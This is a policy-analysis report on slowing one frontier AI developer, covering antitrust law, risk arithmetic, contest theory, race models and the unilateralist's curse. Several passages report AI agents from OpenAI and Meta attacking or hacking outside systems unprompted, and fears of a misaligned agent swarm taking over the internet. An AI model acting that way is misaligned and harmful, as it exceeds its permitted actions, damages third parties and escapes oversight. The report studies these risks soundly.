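# When Safety-Motivated Actors May Act to Slow a Specific AI Developer

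## What it means to slow one AI developer, and who might do it

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are the best known, Meta competes with them, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up. These companies, and state projects of the same rank, are usually called frontier developers. Many of the people who build these models, including several chief executives, believe that the models could do catastrophic harm by escaping human control or by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

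Most proposals to reduce the danger from AI by slowing down would apply to every developer at once. Some people have the narrower idea of slowing one developer if it is more dangerous than the others. For example, a competitor could hire away its engineers, a chip supplier could turn down its orders, or a campaign group could attack its reputation. Targeted interference is action meant to slow one named developer, called the target, rather than the whole field or oneself. This report considers safety-motivated actors, whose stated reason for acting is to reduce the danger from AI. The definition relies on stated reasons because outsiders can rarely check a motive, and a rival that slows a competitor for safety's sake also stands to make money from it.

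*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an early survey of the options, uses "slowing" to mean a general fall in the speed of AI progress, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, or a halt to whole categories of research until there is strong confidence in their safety. All of these can happen without anyone singling out a company. Targeted interference is more hostile because someone decides that a particular developer should go slower than it wants to, usually without its agreement.

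### Four things that resemble it

An invented case with four AI developers makes the boundaries easier to see. R has the most capable models and is careless with them. S is careful, has somewhat less capable models than R, and is considering whether to act against R. T is in the middle on both capability and care. U is small and reckless.

Suppose S hires R's best chip engineer. If S needs a chip engineer, this is ordinary competition, and R's loss is a side effect. One test is whether S would still have made the offer if R could replace her immediately. If not, the point of the hire was to slow R. By that test, Meta's recruiting drive of 2025 looks like competition. Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg prefers "misspending a couple of hundred billion"* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. But Meta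 was staffing a new laboratory of its own and wanted the people for their work. Motives can be mixed, and a job offer alone doesn't reveal them.

Competition can also serve safety without being intended to slow a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". The rival loses some recruits, but the purpose is to change how it works.

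Self-restraint is easier to recognise. S might delay its own next training run, as Anthropic did in November 2026, which wouldn't affect R except perhaps by embarrassing it. Grace's list of options includes a borderline case, in which laboratories publish less of the research that helps other laboratories. A developer that stops publishing restrains itself but also slows everyone else a little. If S kept sharing its results with T and cut off only R, that would be targeted interference.

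In a mutual agreement, the developers who slow down have consented to do so. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe a detailed version of such an agreement in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only once the agreed conditions hold. If R, S and T all signed up to this, none of them would be a target, but R would be one if S and T agreed between themselves to hold it back.

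A general slowdown reduces the pace of all frontier developers, most reliably by law. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei saying of Anthropic's lobbying that the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, a group that includes Anthropic. A general slowdown is harder to distinguish from a targeted one when a rule applies to every developer but only one would fail it. For example, S could lobby for a testing standard that it already meets and R does not. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes a similar accusation against Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that Anthropic calls only for regulation that gives it an advantage, such as making compulsory the audits it already carries out. A rule that favours its sponsor is not necessarily a bad rule or a disguised attack, but the wording of a proposal is poor evidence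 of whether it targets a particular developer.

### Why anyone would single out one developer

Much of the reason is race pressure. Suppose two developers would both like more time for safety work. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing wins customers from a rival that slows down and avoids losing them to one that races. Both therefore race and end up with less time than they wanted. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found industry leaders describing their own position in much the same way, saying that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single company can risk starting it.

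The record so far fits the theory. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory paused. The race is also worse than a contest for profit because, as Felstead points out, each developer may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going. Anthropic has justified its existence this way, arguing in a statement quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

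The same reasoning easily leads to targeted interference. If S is right to race because R is careless, S also has a reason to want R slowed, and slowing R might do more good than another month of S's own work. Appeals to the whole field may also slow the wrong companies. Grace reports the writer Scott Alexander's worry that public criticism of AI progress mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones arrive first. A measure aimed at R would avoid this problem if it worked on R.

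All this depends on developers differing in how careful they are and how far ahead they are. Amodei believes that differences in care are large, or at least can be, because the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, such as how they train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A developer's lead matters because the same carelessness does more damage at the frontier than two years behind it, and because a developer with rivals close behind can't wait long without losing its lead.

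Ranking real companies by care is harder than ranking R and U. In the most serious incident of the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An observer might have concluded that OpenAI was R. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned against reading the incident as one company's failure, since similar though milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A Meta model had also hacked another company. Days later, Meta's chief executive published a different theory of the danger, reported by Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Someone who shares Zuckerberg's view and wants to single out a developer would look for the one gathering the most power, which could well be S if S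 ever took the lead. So two sincere safety-motivated actors can choose opposite targets.

### Who could act, and how

Grace observed that talk of slowing AI makes people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, which encourages them to drop the subject, though most of the options are far more mundane. An actor has five main ways to slow a single developer. It can take away the developer's staff. It can withhold compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) or access to other companies' models. It can use lawsuits, lobbying or regulation. It can use publicity to make the developer lose customers, recruits or goodwill. And it can secretly sabotage the developer's work.

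A rival developer can use nearly all of these, and it also understands the technology. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, has suggested letting competitors examine each other's new models for a week or two. In remarks quoted in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), he said they would spot problems that officials miss and "have an incentive to keep the others honest". But rivals also have an incentive to find fault where there is none, which is a persistent problem with relying on them to protect safety.

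Suppliers and investors have fewer ways to slow a developer, but strong ones. Losing a cloud provider or the next round of funding hurts a developer immediately, whereas the loss of a few engineers may take months to show. Campaign groups control no chips and employ no model-builders, so they depend on publicity, courts and legislators. Employees can leave, refuse particular work or warn the public, and they are better placed than any outsider to commit sabotage. Their best-known collective effort so far did not single out a developer. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

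States can do the most to slow a developer, and the US government showed in the summer of 2026 how quickly a state can stop one developer's sales. It intervened twice over fears about cyberattacks, first against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Anthropic's best models were off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Whether this was targeted interference depends on what the officials wanted. If they meant only to keep particular models from the public until they were safer, the delay to the company was a by-product.

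### The pacing statements of September 2026

Until that autumn, a company that wanted a slower race had few declared allies. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of them would try to do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier developer, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would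 need government support.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk replied about an hour later, Altman at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, at seven in the evening. Hassabis said that the details still needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the whole thing was a bid to capture the regulators. He had a point about self-restraint, at least, since Altman himself said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

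The heads of two important companies objected to slowing down. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did so two days before the essay appeared, arguing that market forces already made companies careful and that no new laws were necessary. Mark Zuckerberg objected afterwards. In a post that Huamani quotes, he wrote that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace that safe training requires. He rejected coordination but still accepted the need for care. Huang, too, thought that each company should pace itself until it was confident of releasing something the market would appreciate.

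Developers that agree to slow down have a reason to care about any that decline, because if four slow down and a fifth does not, the fifth may end up in front. A refusal by Nvidia has a different effect, since it supplies the chips that a refusing developer would need. One option is to leave the unwilling companies to public authorities. Amodei wanted governments to require outside evaluators at every frontier company. Altman had proposed an international body, led by the United States, that would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage for compliance, as Axios summarised the plan. The other option is for the willing companies to apply the pressure themselves, in which case it matters a great deal whether they act separately or together. The pacing statements alone drew a lawsuit.

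### Acting alone and acting together under antitrust law

US antitrust law is far more lenient towards one firm acting alone than towards firms that agree with each other. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers single firms, forbids monopolising a market or attempting to. A company without a monopoly, or a real prospect of one, can usually choose whom to supply. Section 1 covers agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, fall under the per se rule, which means courts condemn them without asking whether the parties had a good reason. The European Union's treaty similarly distinguishes abuse by a dominant firm (Article 102) from agreements between firms (Article 101).

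A safety motive may not be much of a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward pauses triggered by a failed safety test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside the agreement. But he would not expect a company's lawyers to rely on that, since the company could owe triple damages. He sees little legal risk if each developer decides on its own to pause, and considerable risk if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's products.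 The commitments and penalties that would keep developers to a pause are also the evidence that an agreement exists.

Both *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) and Anthropic, which that paper quotes, treat uncertainty about antitrust law as itself an obstacle to cooperation. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that the US antitrust agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That promise would cover companies that cooperate on safety, which is quite different from combining against a competitor. If one company alone stops selling a rival developer access to its models, the rival will struggle to bring a claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act unless the company is close to a monopoly. If the company first agrees with another company to cut the rival off together, the rival can sue them both under section 1.

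## When slowing one developer reduces the overall danger

Suppose the most important factor is which developer first builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Each developer has some chance of being first, and some chance of causing the catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is the product of these two chances for each developer, added up across all developers.

Among the same four invented developers, R, the careless leader, has a 0.5 chance of being first and a 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. Those chances are 0.2 and 0.1 for careful S, 0.2 and 0.2 for T, which is in the middle, and 0.1 and 0.5 for small, reckless U. Multiplying each developer's two chances and adding the results gives an overall risk of 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.26.

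Now S does something that cuts R's chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.2. Unless the whole field stops, the missing 0.3 goes to other developers. This is replacement: R's staff, customers, compute or lead pass to its competitors, and one of them gets there first instead. If the interference takes a share *q* of first place from the target, the overall risk falls by

*q* × (the target's risk − the average risk of the developers that gain),

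where developers that gain more count for more in the average. If the average is higher than the target's own risk, the answer is negative and the interference has made things worse.

| Developer | Chance of catastrophe if first | Chance of being first, before | After, if the others gain in proportion | After, if U gains everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| S | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
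| T | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| U | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| **Overall risk** | | **0.26** | **0.236** | **0.32** |

If the others gain in proportion to the chances they already had, their average risk is 0.22. The overall risk then falls by 0.3 × 0.08, or 0.024, which is a small reduction for crippling the leader. If U hires all of R's engineers and takes its place, the overall risk rises to 0.32. If S gains everything R loses, it falls to 0.20. Crippling R can therefore lower or raise the overall risk by nearly a quarter, depending on who benefits. If S and T share equally whatever U doesn't take, U needs to pick up only about 43% of R's losses to cancel the reduction in risk.

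This makes targeted interference harder to justify than it first looks, because R has to be more dangerous than its replacements by a margin larger than the likely error in the estimate. In the proportional case, S would gain nothing if R's true risk were 0.22 rather than 0.3, and nobody can currently measure a real company's risk precisely enough to distinguish the two.

The leader may also be the wrong developer to slow. Driving U out of the race would lower the overall risk to about 0.233, slightly lower than cutting R's chances by three-fifths would, even though U had only a 0.1 chance of being first.

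The same calculation applies to a developer considering stopping on its own. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley imagined a company that gives itself an 80% chance of developing AI safely and gives anyone else in the race 60%. If those estimates are right, stopping alone is a bad choice, because each 10-percentage-point drop in the company's chance of finishing first adds two percentage points to the overall risk.

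The analysis so far treats each developer's risk as fixed, but slowing the leader narrows its lead, and developers in a close race may cut corners. If this raises every developer's risk by a tenth, the 0.236 becomes 0.2596 and almost all of the gain is lost.

### What contest theory adds

Economists have studied how rivals for a prize harm each other since at least 1989, when Edward Lazear published a model of employees competing for promotion. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) quotes his definition of sabotage as costly action by one worker that reduces another's output. This covers withholding information or spreading rumours as well as breaking things, so most kinds of targeted interference would count. The model's main result is that a bigger gap between the winner's pay and the losers' pay makes people both work harder and sabotage more.

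Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in a paper also called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested this on 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt. In each group of four, one student played an employer who set the pay, and the other three competed. A competitor could buy effort, which raised their own output, and sabotage, which lowered both rivals' output. Luck also affected output, and the competitor with the highest output won the larger prize. Each group played thirty rounds.

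In the basic version, average sabotage was 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 50 when everyone got the same pay, and 11.0 when there was a prize to win. It rose with the prize gap, but only about half as steeply as the theory predicts for people who care only about money. When the instructions described a workplace and used the word "sabotage", the average over all contracts fell from 9.5 to 7.1. When the players could message each other, it fell to 4.4, partly because many employers then chose high, equal pay. The effect of the messages had disappeared by the last round, when nobody had a future with the group to protect.

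The winner in frontier AI stands to gain an enormous amount, so on this theory developers should want to harm their rivals whether or not they care about safety.

A developer also has more reason to slow a rival when there are few competitors. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied lobbyists competing for a favour and pointed out that harming one rival helps all the others. In the example, S alone bears the burden of slowing R but gains just 0.12 of the 0.3 that R loses, and T gains the same amount without doing anything. With only two developers, S would gain the whole 0.3, and with fifty, slowing R would hardly be worth the effort. Konrad therefore calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, and there are few frontier developers.

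A safety-motivated actor wants to reduce danger rather than win, so it has a reason to mind this side effect when U gains for free, but not when T does.

Konrad's point has little experimental support. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that in their earlier experiments the number of contestants made almost no difference to behaviour. But in their 2009 experiment each act of sabotage hit every rival, so no bystander could profit. If the earlier experiments worked the same way, they didn't test Konrad's mechanism.

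Contest theory also suggests that the strongest contestant will attract the most sabotage, because weakening a strong rival improves the saboteur's chance of winning more than weakening a weak one. Balafoutas and colleagues found some evidence for this in judo. Referees give a penalty called a shido for minor infringements, such as bending back an opponent's finger or defending too passively, which the study counts as sabotage. Until 2009, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent a small score. The International Judo Federation then made the first shido a warning that didn't affect the score. The researchers compared 1,422 World Championship fights from before and after the change.

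The share of fighters with no shido fell from 66.3% to 42.3%, and the average number per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. The average had been falling before the rule change, so an existing trend doesn't explain the jump. The share with two or more shido tripled, from 10% to 30.3%, even though the consequences of the second and later ones had not changed. The researchers attribute this to fighters starting to foul about half a minute earlier and then continuing.

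Fighters also committed more fouls against higher-ranked opponents, and lower-ranked fighters committed slightly more fouls, though both correlations were weak (0.15 and −0.04). This pattern fits the theory, but it is poor evidence that people seek out the ablest rival in order to harm them, because judo fighters don't choose their opponents and someone facing a stronger opponent has more attacks to block.

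If the theory is right, R will attract attacks mainly for being ahead rather than for being careless. S would attract the same attacks if it took the lead, and by the formula, slowing S would raise the overall risk. Starting from the original numbers, each 0.1 drop in S's chance of finishing first raises it by 0.02, if the other developers gain in proportion to their existing chances.

### What slowing the leader does to its lead

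Sabotage may also make the race closer. Hsueh finds in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that when the winner takes everything, sabotage often leaves the contestants with equal chances of winning.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a closer race affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, then picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 0.3.

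Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity, and a disaster at 0. If enmity is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up:

1. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead *D* and the enmity *e*. To win, the runner-up has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*.
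2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).
4. The runner-up leaves the leader alone as long as letting it win is worth at least as much as winning, which is true when *s* is no more than *D*/*e*.

So the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

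Suppose the enmity between two teams is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 0.4. If someone slows it by 0.3, it still wins, but its safety level drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.7. If someone slows it by the full 0.6, the teams are level and neither can take any precautions without falling behind. The danger falls again only when the old leader is far enough behind to give the new one a comfortable lead, so slowing the leader only partway is worse than not slowing it at all.

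Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions can be used to calculate the effect of removing a particular team from the race, a question they don't address. With four teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the average chance of disaster is about 0.61 before anyone acts. If the remaining teams choose their safety levels again after a removal, removing the leader leaves the chance at 0.61, because the gap between second and third is on average as wide as the gap between first and second. Removing the runner-up lowers it to about 0.29, and removing the third or fourth team changes nothing.

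This seems to contradict the earlier example, in which slowing the leader helped a little and removing the last-placed developer helped slightly more. The results differ because the causes of carelessness differ. In the model, every team would take full precautions if it faced no competition. In the example, R is careless by temperament and wouldn't use a longer lead for safety. Real developers are presumably careless for both reasons. An actor who wants to slow the leader therefore has to judge whether the leader would use a longer lead for safety. If it would, the better target is whoever is close behind it.

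Lifland (2026) makes a proposal that follows this logic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and the US government to seek an international agreement. If China's government were determined to race regardless, he would have the Americans go as slowly as they could without losing, while slowing China to gain more time. Slowing the runner-up makes sense in that plan because the leader would be going slowly too; otherwise, it would only help the leader win.

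The evidence is mixed on whether leading developers spend their leads on safety. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

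### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

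In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", explaining that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These gaps limit what anyone can gain by slowing the leader. If the leader is three months ahead and someone holds it up for a year, the next developer builds the first dangerous system three months later than the leader would have. In a comment on Amodei's first essay, the writer Stephen Downes quotes Anthropic's statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

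The limit would be higher if other developers adjust their pace to the leader's. Slowing the leader would then slow them a little too, and the formula leaves out that benefit. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race.

The actual effect of a delay can be far below the limit. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is postponing a training run while its researchers continue to improve their methods, and the run will benefit from those improvements.

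Few outsiders could delay a competitor's main training run by six weeks. If one did, and the target's research continued, the world would gain a few days. At that rate, assuming the effect simply adds up, gaining a month would take well over a year of such delays. Depriving the target of its best researchers, or of the compute they use for experiments, should do more because it interferes with the research itself.

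Repeated restrictions also cause more delay than a single one. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on improving later models. If these waits continued while AI took over AI research, Lifland's group estimates that they would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

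Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate similar delays to the arrival of superintelligence, 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day one. They say the delay is no longer than this because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a result from an independent model would be, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland describes his estimates for the longer wait as highly uncertain.

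A chosen delay also differs from an imposed one. Anthropic reassigned staff to safety work and can use the six weeks as it likes. A company that has lost its engineers or chips to a hostile rival would probably assign all its remaining staff to catching up.

### Retaliation and catching up

R can also retaliate against S. Suppose that S's attack has worked and the others have gained in proportion, so that R's chance of being first is 0.2 and S's is 0.32. If R then pushes S back down to 0.2, where it started, and R, T and U gain in proportion, the overall risk returns to exactly 0.26. T and U are both further ahead than before S acted, and if R hits any harder, the danger is greater than it was at the start. When a careful developer starts a fight, retaliation does more harm to everyone's safety, because that developer's place in the race was keeping the risk down.

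Hostility can increase the danger even if nobody manages to damage anyone. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6 when the enmity is 0.5. If a quarrel raises the enmity to 0.75, the leader can maintain only 0.4. The chance of disaster rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although the developers' capabilities haven't changed. Konrad's model supports a similar conclusion, since the possibility of sabotage can lead contestants to spend more on the contest as a whole. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, which is close to the opposite of targeted interference.

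A target that doesn't retaliate may still catch up. It can hire new engineers, find another supplier, and put some of the resources idled by the delay to other uses in the meantime. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway, which nobody outside the company can easily check. The same doubt applies to an imposed delay, because an attacker that blocks a training run may just free the chips for something else.

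Although his estimates are small, Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it useful as practice for longer ones. Amodei hopes for a much longer total delay. Gould and Bostock quote his September essay's claim that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but they reply that his current proposals wouldn't provide that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer of a 14-day wait to slowing down to 85.

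A few weeks could matter a great deal if a defence or a law were nearly ready. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from AI company staff, asks for the option to gain time for such purposes, including better security and stronger oversight. Timing is the best argument for briefly slowing a single developer, but it holds only if someone is doing the work that the delay is meant to protect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the whole frontier needed predictable and verifiable pacing. He also said that companies had to use the extra time to put serious controls in place. A rival that slows R can't make R use the time that way.

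## Acting on one's own judgement: the unilateralist's curse

A decision to slow R relies on estimates of how dangerous R is, how dangerous the other developers are and who would take R's place. Any of these estimates can be wrong, and S isn't the only one making them. Suppose that S and T, along with a chip supplier, an investor and a campaign group, could each slow R, and that all five care only about reducing the danger. If four of them decide that slowing R would backfire and the fifth disagrees, the fifth can still go ahead.

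Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning agents can take an action on its own judgement, the action is taken more often than it should be, because the agent with the highest opinion of it decides for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

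### How the curse works

In the model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an act. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and is independent of everyone else's error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive, and one agent is enough. If *p* is the chance that a single agent mistakes a harmful act for a good one, the chance that the harmful act happens is

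1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent wrongly acts only if its error is above +1, which has a 16% chance of happening. With five agents, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the act happens 58% of the time. With ten agents, it happens 82% of the time.

In the earlier example, R had a 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe if it came first, and the developers that gained when R was slowed averaged 0.22. If R's true figure is only 0.18, lowering its chance of coming first by 0.3 raises the overall risk by 0.012. Suppose the five actors know everything except R's figure, which they estimate with a standard deviation of 0.04. Any actor who overestimates it by more than 0.04 will act, and the chance that at least one does is again 58%. An error of four percentage points would be remarkably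 small for anyone estimating the risk from a real AI company.

The problem in the model comes from letting the highest estimate decide, not from selfishness or bias. As a group of independent judges grows, its highest estimate gets further from the truth, even though its average estimate gets closer. With five agents, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value, so an act worth −1 looks slightly worthwhile to the agent who rates it highest. The same problem in auctions is known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

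Having many agents helps when an act is good. The chance that all five overlook an act worth +1 is about one in 10,000. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the flipside of the curse: if one state finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it. S could likewise share its safety methods with R without needing other developers to agree. If S has misjudged R, sharing would probably do less damage than attacking R.

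### What the cures ask of someone about to act

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position should reduce their likelihood of acting alone by enough to eliminate the excess unilateral action. They can do this in several ways.

The obvious one is to talk first. S could show the others its evidence against R and hear theirs. Ideally R would take part, since it knows the most about its own safeguards. But if R learns that S plans to hire its engineers, it can raise their pay, and a conversation between S and T about slowing R could later look like an agreement against R. Talking may not settle the matter, because people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. Talking may also discourage interference for the wrong reason. In the experiments in *Paternalism in Groups* (2023), people who individually preferred to intervene in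 someone else's choice often avoided proposing it when deciding in a group.

In the model, the chance that the harmful act goes ahead falls from 58% to 3% if a majority of the five agents must approve it. It falls to 16% if one arbitrarily chosen agent, such as the tallest, decides for everyone, because one agent has fewer chances to err than five. Scientists have made a similar decision as a group, though by consensus rather than a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

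If S can't hold a vote, it can imagine one, and act only if it expects most of those able to slow R to vote in favour. S can do this without contacting a competitor, but it has to judge fairly what people who disagree with it think. Bostrom and colleagues expect even inaccurate guesses to help somewhat, provided that the agents keenest to act realise that they are the keenest.

It is unclear who should have a vote, real or imagined. Bostrom and colleagues consider five nations voting on a geoengineering project that one of them intends to carry out whatever the result, and they see a case for excluding that nation from the vote. R would be in a similar position, because it would hardly accept a verdict against itself. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act affects, which for frontier AI means nearly everyone.

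S can also correct its own estimate without consulting anyone. It should assume that its decision matters only when everyone else has decided against acting, and so act only if the act looks clearly good, not just better than nothing. If the act was as likely to be good as bad before anyone estimated its value, and that value typically varies as much as the errors in the estimates, the best threshold for acting is 0.54 standard deviations for two agents and 1 for four. With four agents and an act worth −1 on the same scale, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of them acts from 50% to 9%. If the act is worth +1, at least one still acts 94% of the time. One standard deviation in R's case is 0.04, so each of four actors should act only if it puts R's chance of catastrophe at 0.26 or more, rather than at anything above 0.22.

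The last option is to defer to laws and other existing institutions. For AI, this could mean waiting a long time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had largely resisted binding regulation, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the United States can't pause because China won't. Deferring to national law also recreates the problem among countries, since the government that likes a project most is most likely to allow it.

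People don't seem to make these corrections reliably on their own. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants often acted when acting seemed only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome held them back, and this reduced excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The few companies able to slow a frontier developer are in that situation, but fear of blame won't do much to restrain anyone who expects to act in secret.

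### Where interference differs from the model

A single party can carry out some kinds of interference alone. A rival can hire away a key engineer or a supplier can turn down R's order, and R can't easily recover the months it loses. The curse is milder when others can reverse an act, but they then waste effort undoing it, and the two sides may end up in what Bostrom and colleagues call a tug-of-war.

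Other kinds of action need many participants. If R has five chip suppliers and needs only one of them, all five must refuse to sell to it before it slows down. This reverses the curse. A harmful boycott would almost never happen, but a good one, worth +1, would win the support of all five only 42% of the time. A lawsuit needs only one plaintiff, but a judge has to agree before the court restrains R. So the curse is a stronger argument against quietly hiring away R's staff than against asking a court or regulator to act.

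The model also assumes that an act has the same value whoever does it, but hiring away R's engineers can lower the overall risk if S does it and raise it if U does. Several actors may also act at once, so that two who each meant to delay R by three months delay it by six.

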